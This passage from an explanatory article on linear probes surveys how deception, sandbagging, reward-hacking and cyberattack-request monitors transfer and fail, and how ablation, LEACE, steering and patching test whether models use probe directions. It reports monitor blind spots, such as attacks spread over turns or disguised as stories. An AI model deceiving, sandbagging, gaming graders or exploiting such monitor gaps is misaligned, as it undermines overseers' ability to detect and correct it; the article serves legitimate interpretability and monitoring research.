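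A probe can also transfer well because the datasets share a confound. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect AUROCs for a deception probe in all six transfers between three subject areas. However, the prompts in every area shared a template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. Changing the topic cannot reveal this confound because the format stays the same.

### Choosing a better direction from the same training data

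Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, studied a case where the information was present but the probe had learned a poor direction. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Apollo's role-play dataset and tested them on a sandbagging dataset and two insider-trading datasets. In one insider-trading dataset, the model writes a report to its manager, and in the other it answers a direct question about what it did.

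The 100 principal components along which the role-play examples varied most contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive responses in the target datasets. Probes trained on each target dataset using only these components had AUROCs between 0.869 and 0.950. A probe trained on the full role-play activations had an AUROC of 0.706 on the insider-trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging.

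Yoo and Skapars then searched for a few components that would transfer. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on labelled target examples, while still fitting the probe's weights to role-play alone. With about 15 components, AUROC on other examples from the target datasets rose to 0.929 for the reports and 0.832 for sandbagging. The search uses target labels, so its results are an upper limit and it is not a usable method. Keeping the components with the greatest variance, or those the original probe weighted most heavily, did much worse.

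One method needed no target labels. It took the role-play examples at the two extremes of each component and had a language model describe the contrast, then rate how likely it was to carry over to other settings. The model did the rating twice, and the method kept the 19 components that received the highest score both times. Restricting the role-play probe to these components raised its AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, closing 78 per cent of the gap to the upper limit, and from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 25 per cent. The third dataset was uninformative because the original probe already did well on it and nearly every selection method gave similar results.

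The descriptions of transferable components were more abstract, while the original probe relied more on surface features of the role-play data. This is consistent with the probe having learned a confound, but Yoo and Skapars did not change the components while the model was running, so the descriptions are unconfirmed. The evidence also comes from one model and one training dataset.

Their starting point differs from the result of the 2026 test described earlier. Both studies transferred a probe from role-play to sandbagging in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and averaged over the response, but one obtained an AUROC of 0.606 and the other 0.157. They used different layers, and their procedures differed in other ways too. A transfer score is therefore little evidence about a pair of datasets unless the layer, tokens and fitting method are reported with it.

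### Monitoring cyberattack requests in Gemini

A monitor in use receives inputs that differ from its training data in many ways at once. Kramár and colleagues used different prompts to train their Gemini probes, choose thresholds and test the probes, and they made each test set differ in kind from the other data. For example, they set the threshold using harmless prompts unrelated to coding, then tested for false alarms on harmless coding prompts.

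Several test sets separate attacks from the properties that usually accompany them. Harmless questions about security, such as how a famous breach happened, share the vocabulary of attack requests. Some harmless conversations develop like gradual attacks but never become malicious. The long inputs surround both harmful and harmless requests with large amounts of code, so length alone does not distinguish them. The attacks appear at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code.

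The mean-pooled linear probe described earlier failed on these long inputs, but a version using the same trained weights and the maximum of a running average caught nearly all the attacks. The direction had therefore been responding to attacks all along. If the researchers had wanted to train only on short prompts, refitting the direction would have been the wrong fix.

One solution was to train on long inputs. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88 per cent of long attacks when trained only on short prompts and 1.3 per cent when trained on long ones as well. But the long inputs made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers preferred a probe that computes a weighted average within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. Trained only on short prompts, it missed 3 per cent of long attacks and gave false alarms on 1.2 per cent of harmless long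 inputs.

The probe still had weaknesses in other tests. It raised false alarms on 6.7 per cent of harmless security questions, compared with 0.7 per cent of short coding prompts, so the topic probably still had some influence. It missed 26 per cent of attacks spread over several turns and 42 per cent of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. Passing the most uncertain 8 per cent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either system alone, though the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem of attackers adapting to the monitor.

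### Monitoring reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a task or its grading. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire detects it using a direction computed as a difference of means from simple synthetic code examples. To check that the direction didn't just reflect a spurious correlation, the researchers looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests but not in ordinary use. Another described a machine-learning system that hid information in an image to recover later.

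Neither text resembles a programming exercise, so the direction probably captures something more general than the style of the code used to build it. Goodfire also reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when they read the monitored model's written reasoning.

The texts are about gaming a measure, but a model that reads them is not gaming anything, so a probe on this direction might respond to the subject of cheating as well as to the act. The two properties disagree when a model discusses reward hacking while doing its task honestly, or cheats without mentioning it. Testing both cases would show how well the probe distinguishes an agent that exploits a flaw in a grader from one that reports it.

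## Testing whether the model uses the direction

A probe can follow the intended concept on every kind of test data and still detect information that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed how easily this happens by training models on a task for which one property was useless.

The models' task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers trained one group of models only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They trained a second group on the same amount of data with mixed tenses. They then trained probes (small neural networks, not linear ones) to distinguish past from present tense in new sentences. For one type of model, the probe was 82.8 per cent accurate in the first group and 82.9 per cent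 in the second.

Much of this information came from the word vectors that the models started with, which other researchers had trained on other text. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to 63 or 64 per cent in both groups, still above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In an artificial version of the task, models only had to compare the first letters of two strings, and the letter c appeared at random in half of the strings. A probe could still detect the c with accuracy well above chance, though less reliably in models with smaller internal representations. Current language models have much larger representations, so they probably have more room for information they do not need. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a recent case in which a model's activations linearly encoded moral framing that had no measurable effect on its verdicts.

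If the model does not use the information a probe finds, that information cannot explain why the model refuses a request, and editing it will not change the refusals. A monitor can still use the information to flag harmful requests, but further training might end its correlation with harmfulness, since the model's behaviour does not depend on it.

### Removing one direction

The most direct test is ablation, which removes an activation's component along a direction while the model runs. If v is a direction of length 1, the new activation is

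h′ = h − (h·v)v

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (2, 1). Their dot product is 2, so ablation subtracts 2v, which is (1.2, 1.6), and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of v and the new activation is 0. This is true of every ablated activation, so a probe with weights v would now give every example the same score. The model continues from the new activation, and the researcher checks whether its output changes.

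*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies this test to a behaviour it calls derailing. The direction came from layer 40 of an 80-layer model, but the ablation covered every layer because later layers can otherwise write the same component back. Derailed answers fell from 21 of 50 to 9 in one test and from 23 of 50 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction instead gave counts of 19 and 23.

Comparison with a random direction is essential because almost any change to the activations can disrupt a model. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that removing the direction for one kind of moral concern damaged text about that concern more than text about others. But the experiment did not test a random direction, and the paper acknowledges that the result could be a generic effect of intervening.

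Even a random direction of the same length may be too mild a comparison. In 5,120 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for 1/5,120 of the variance in the activations. A probe's direction often accounts for much more, so removing it changes the activations more. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) therefore also removed random directions with nearly the same variance as the probe's. Removing these had almost no effect on the models' accuracy.

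If ablating a direction has a much larger effect than ablating random directions, later layers depend on something encoded along it. A null result is harder to interpret, because the ablation may have left the concept in place.

### What one ablation leaves behind

Jiang illustrates this with an activation that contains the same label twice, h = (y, y), and a probe that uses only the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can use the second copy. If the model's later layers use the second copy, the ablation does not change the output, even though the model depends on the label. If they use the first copy, the output changes, even though the label is still available in the activation.

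Jiang studied small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply a bracket is nested. The models lost close to a third of their accuracy on the bracket task when the probe's direction was removed, yet a probe refitted to the ablated activations did as well as the original. Refitting takes one extra probe and shows whether the ablation removed the information about the label or only one way of decoding it.

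A theorem from Belrose and colleagues explains why the label can still be decoded after ablation. They proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. With two classes, ablating a single direction makes the averages equal only if that direction is the difference of means. In the example with two copies, the difference of means is proportional to (1, 1), and ablating that direction would remove both copies. Jiang's probes used logistic regression, whose weights usually point in a different direction, so the finding does not apply equally to difference-of-means probes.

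### Amnesic probing

A researcher can remove more by repeating the procedure. They fit a probe, remove its direction from all the activations, fit a new probe to what is left, and continue until no linear probe does better than guessing. The rest of the model then runs on the remaining activations. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used this method on the last layer of BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

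In the main test, BERT could see the words it had to predict and got 94 per cent of them right before any removal. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
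| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The probe found the start of a phrase far more often than the 59 per cent expected from guessing, but removing that information did not make word prediction worse, so BERT's last layer apparently does not need it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the information at an earlier layer. By contrast, removing information about the 12 parts of speech harmed word prediction much more than removing random directions did.

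The most dramatic-looking fall, to 7.1 per cent for grammatical relations, is weak evidence because it involved removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing dimensions at random was nearly as damaging. When the researchers hid the words to be predicted, accuracy was 4.67 per cent after removing grammatical relations, the same as after random removal.

Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed too much. They gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the word-prediction layer. Accuracy recovered to 92.7 per cent for the 45 parts of speech but only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing a property damaged word prediction. Six properties are too few to measure the correlation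 well, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that a probe can decode a property accurately even when the property is unimportant for word prediction.

Jiang repeated the earlier tests with the same method. Two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 per cent of their accuracy, compared with less than 3 per cent when Jiang removed the same number of dimensions at random. One pretrained model had lost only 0.02 per cent when Jiang ablated a single direction. The labels in these tasks were the answers the models had learned to give, so a sound test should show that the models needed them somewhere, and ablating one direction had not shown this.

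### LEACE

Belrose and colleagues' method, LEACE, makes the class averages equal in a single step, with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For two classes, the formula reduces to

h′ = h − [w·(h − m) / (w·Δ)] Δ

where m is the average activation, Δ is the difference of means and w is the weight vector of a probe fitted by least squares. The probe's weights determine how much to subtract, and the difference of means determines the direction of the subtraction.

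The earlier brain-recording example shows why it helps to use both directions. The first channel contains a signal plus a heartbeat, s + d, and the second contains only the heartbeat, d. The best weights for reading the signal are (1, −1), and the difference of means is (2, 0). LEACE subtracts (s, 0), which removes the signal and leaves the heartbeat in both channels, (d, d).

Ordinary ablation does worse with either direction. Ablating (1, −1) leaves d + s/2 in both channels. If the heartbeat follows a bell curve with a variance of 4, a new probe could still recover the signal about 60 per cent of the time. Ablating (1, 0) leaves (0, d), which removes the signal but also the heartbeat in the first channel.

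LEACE often preserves other information well when it removes a concept. When Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, a newly fitted classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. If a model's behaviour stays the same after LEACE, its later layers probably do not depend on the linear information removed at that location.

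Later layers may still use information that linear probes cannot detect. Suppose every negative example has a coordinate of 0, while half the positive ones have 1 and the other half have −1. Both classes have the same average, but a later layer could separate them by their distance from zero. Later layers can also recover the label from tokens that the researcher left unchanged. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed a method that applies LEACE at every layer in turn.

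### When removing a concept damages something else

If a probe's direction is partly a confound, ablating it also removes part of the confound. Kumar and colleagues proved that maximum-margin probes often give weight to a correlated property. Their Theorem 3.2 shows that ablating such a direction either mixes the concept with the correlated property or, if the probe relied only on the correlated property, damages that property and leaves the concept untouched. Further rounds of ablation cannot repair the damage. They generally make the activations shorter, and enough of them can destroy all the information.

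Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents a person's gender and the second their profession, and the model predicts the profession from the sign of the second coordinate alone. Four kinds of people have activations (2, 1), (−2, 1), (2, −1) and (−2, −1), and the model predicts all their professions correctly. A gender probe trained on data in which gender and profession were correlated has the slanted direction (0.8, 0.6).

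Ablating this direction moves (2, 1) to (0.24, −0.32) and (−2, 1) to (−1.2, 1.6). Both people have the same profession, but the model now predicts different ones. The other two examples are mirror images of these, so accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent. Someone using amnesic probing would conclude that the model relied on gender to predict profession, but the model did not use gender until the ablation mixed the two coordinates.

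Kumar and colleagues observed the same problem in text classifiers. Repeatedly removing the concept also destroyed task information, until the classifier could only guess. More task information was lost when the concept correlated more strongly with the task. When they started with a classifier that did not use the concept, removal produced one that either used the concept or was less accurate.

Ablating random directions for comparison does not expose this error. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction barely overlaps with the profession coordinate, so ablating it does little harm, and the damage from ablating the gender probe's direction looks specific to gender. LEACE has the same problem, because the difference of means it removes includes the effect of any confound in the data. Balanced data is the best protection, as it is when training a detector.

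### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation instead of removing a component:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push along v. If the push changes the behaviour more than random vectors of the same length do, pushing along v is enough to change it, but this does not show that the model normally uses v. A null result may only mean that the strength, layer or token was wrong. For example, a steering test in Sahoo and colleagues' study of reasoning formats was inconclusive (p = 0.286).

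A direction can be used to detect and steer a behaviour even when removing that direction from the activations doesn't stop the behaviour. In the earlier training examples, (1, 3) and (−1, −3), the first coordinate is the concept and the second is a confound. Suppose the model shows the behaviour whenever the first coordinate is positive. The difference of means points along (1, 3), while a new text with the concept but a neutral value of the confound has the activation (1, 0).

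The probe gives this text a positive score, so it detects the concept. Subtracting twice the probe's direction, (1, 3), from the activation gives (−1, −6), and the behaviour stops. But ablating the direction gives (0.9, −0.3), and the behaviour continues. Steering worked because the subtraction was large enough to change the first coordinate substantially, while ablation removed only a tenth of it. A researcher who tested detection and steering, but not ablation, would have had no evidence that the direction was mostly a confound.

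In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla compared steering vectors for 950 concepts with the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. If a steering vector represented its concept, the dictionary's direction for that concept should have been one of the vector's main components. It was in at most 0.4 per cent of cases. Mislabelled directions could partly explain this result, since automatic labels are often wrong, but it is a further reason not to infer a vector's meaning from its effect on behaviour.

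### Effects through inactive pathways

Patching replaces an activation's component along a direction with the component from a run on another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching can produce the expected output through a route the model does not normally use.

Their toy network turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. Only the third number carries the input to the output. An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second run into the first along (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the second run. The patch produced this output by using the difference in the first number, which never affects the output, to change the second, which is 0 in every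 unpatched run.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to somebody. The right answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. They searched for a direction that carried the order of the names inside one layer's second processing step. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, but patching the step's entire activation did not reduce it. After they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, patching along what remained reduced the preference by 13.5 per cent.

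By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 140.7 per cent, so the model now favoured the wrong name. After the same correction, the reduction was 127.5 per cent. Makelov and colleagues argue that patches to the residual stream, from which most probes take their activations, are less prone to the illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the correction also rules out good directions. In the toy network, the third number is the one that carries the input, yet when the same correction is applied to its direction, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8. They also point out that the patch in GPT-2 made the model choose the wrong name in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as failing to find any relevant structure.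 Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of the model contribute to the answer, so one part can matter without changing the answer by itself.

The objection weakens the correction as a test, but it doesn't affect the comparison with patching the entire activation. In the toy network, copying both of the first two numbers from the run with input 5 gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. The output changed only when the patch created a combination of numbers that no input would produce, so that change is poor evidence about how the network normally works.

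*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes another such case, in which two parts of an activation always cancel each other, but changing only one alters the output. Exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, according to the paper. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) measures how well researchers can catch misleading interventions. It adds to a pretrained model pathways that have no effect on ordinary prompts, so the correct verdict is known in advance.

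### Separating what the probe reads from what affects the output

A probe's direction may combine information the model uses with information it does not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B while the model followed an instruction to judge factual statements incorrectly. They ranked the latents of a sparse autoencoder by how closely their directions aligned with the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings.

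When the researchers ablated latents that ranked highly in both lists, 13 to 27 per cent of the answers changed, depending on how many latents they removed. Ablating latents that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6 per cent, and ablating random latents changed 1 per cent. Part of this difference arose because the researchers had chosen the shared latents for their influence on the answer. The gap was smaller on statements they had not used for the rankings, at 12.2 per cent compared with 8.5 per cent.

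In a test with 800 statements, ablating the shared latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". The model became less likely to answer "True" but no more truthful, so the result doesn't show that these latents control honesty.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* traces two sets of latents through the layers: those that contribute to a probe's score and those that contribute to the next token. For toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, ablating the latents found only in the first set (the probe-only latents) lowered the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Ablating those found only in the second set left the score at 101.8 and changed the token every time. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where ablating the probe-only latents changed the token in 25 per cent of cases. In a smaller Llama model, ablating the probe-only latents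 had almost no effect on the truthfulness score.

The concept may still affect the model's behaviour even if the next token is unchanged. A model partway through a report about harassment may choose the same next word whether or not it represents a quotation as toxic, and the representation may only affect what the model writes several sentences later. Testing whole responses would give stronger evidence.

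A direction can also become more or less important to the model during training while the probe's accuracy stays high. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* tracks 12 properties in two models and measures how sensitive next-token prediction is to the directions a probe uses, compared with random directions. For several properties, sensitivity peaked and then fell while decodability levelled off. This suggests that a finished model can retain information that mattered more earlier in its training, although measuring sensitivity is not an intervention.

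### One direction, four behaviours

All these tests treat a direction as having one meaning, with a larger component meaning more of the same concept. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a counterexample from a common language model. Hewitt trained a single steering vector to produce four different behaviours, such as writing in a negative tone, each at a different strength. At each strength, the vector steered the model towards only one of the four. In a second experiment, two vectors produced one behaviour each, but their sum produced an unrelated third behaviour.

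One objection is that Hewitt used optimisation to find vectors with these properties, and a difference of means might behave more regularly. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are no more natural, and that optimised vectors often steer better. The experiments show only that such directions exist, not how common they are among directions fitted to labelled examples. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

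The result is still a reason not to name a direction after its effect at one strength. A vector that makes a model's output more negative at a strength of 5 might do something unrelated at 20, so a steering test should cover several strengths and include checks for unintended effects. A higher probe score also may not mean that the model represents the concept more intensely, and adding two directions may not combine their concepts.

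A probe can detect a concept whether or not its direction has a single meaning for the model. Detection only requires reading the activations, and the probe's error rates can be measured on labelled examples. Hewitt agrees that linear probes work well. A monitor for cyberattack requests that catches 97 per cent of attacks in realistic test data would still catch them if adding its direction to the activations had an unrelated effect on the model's output.
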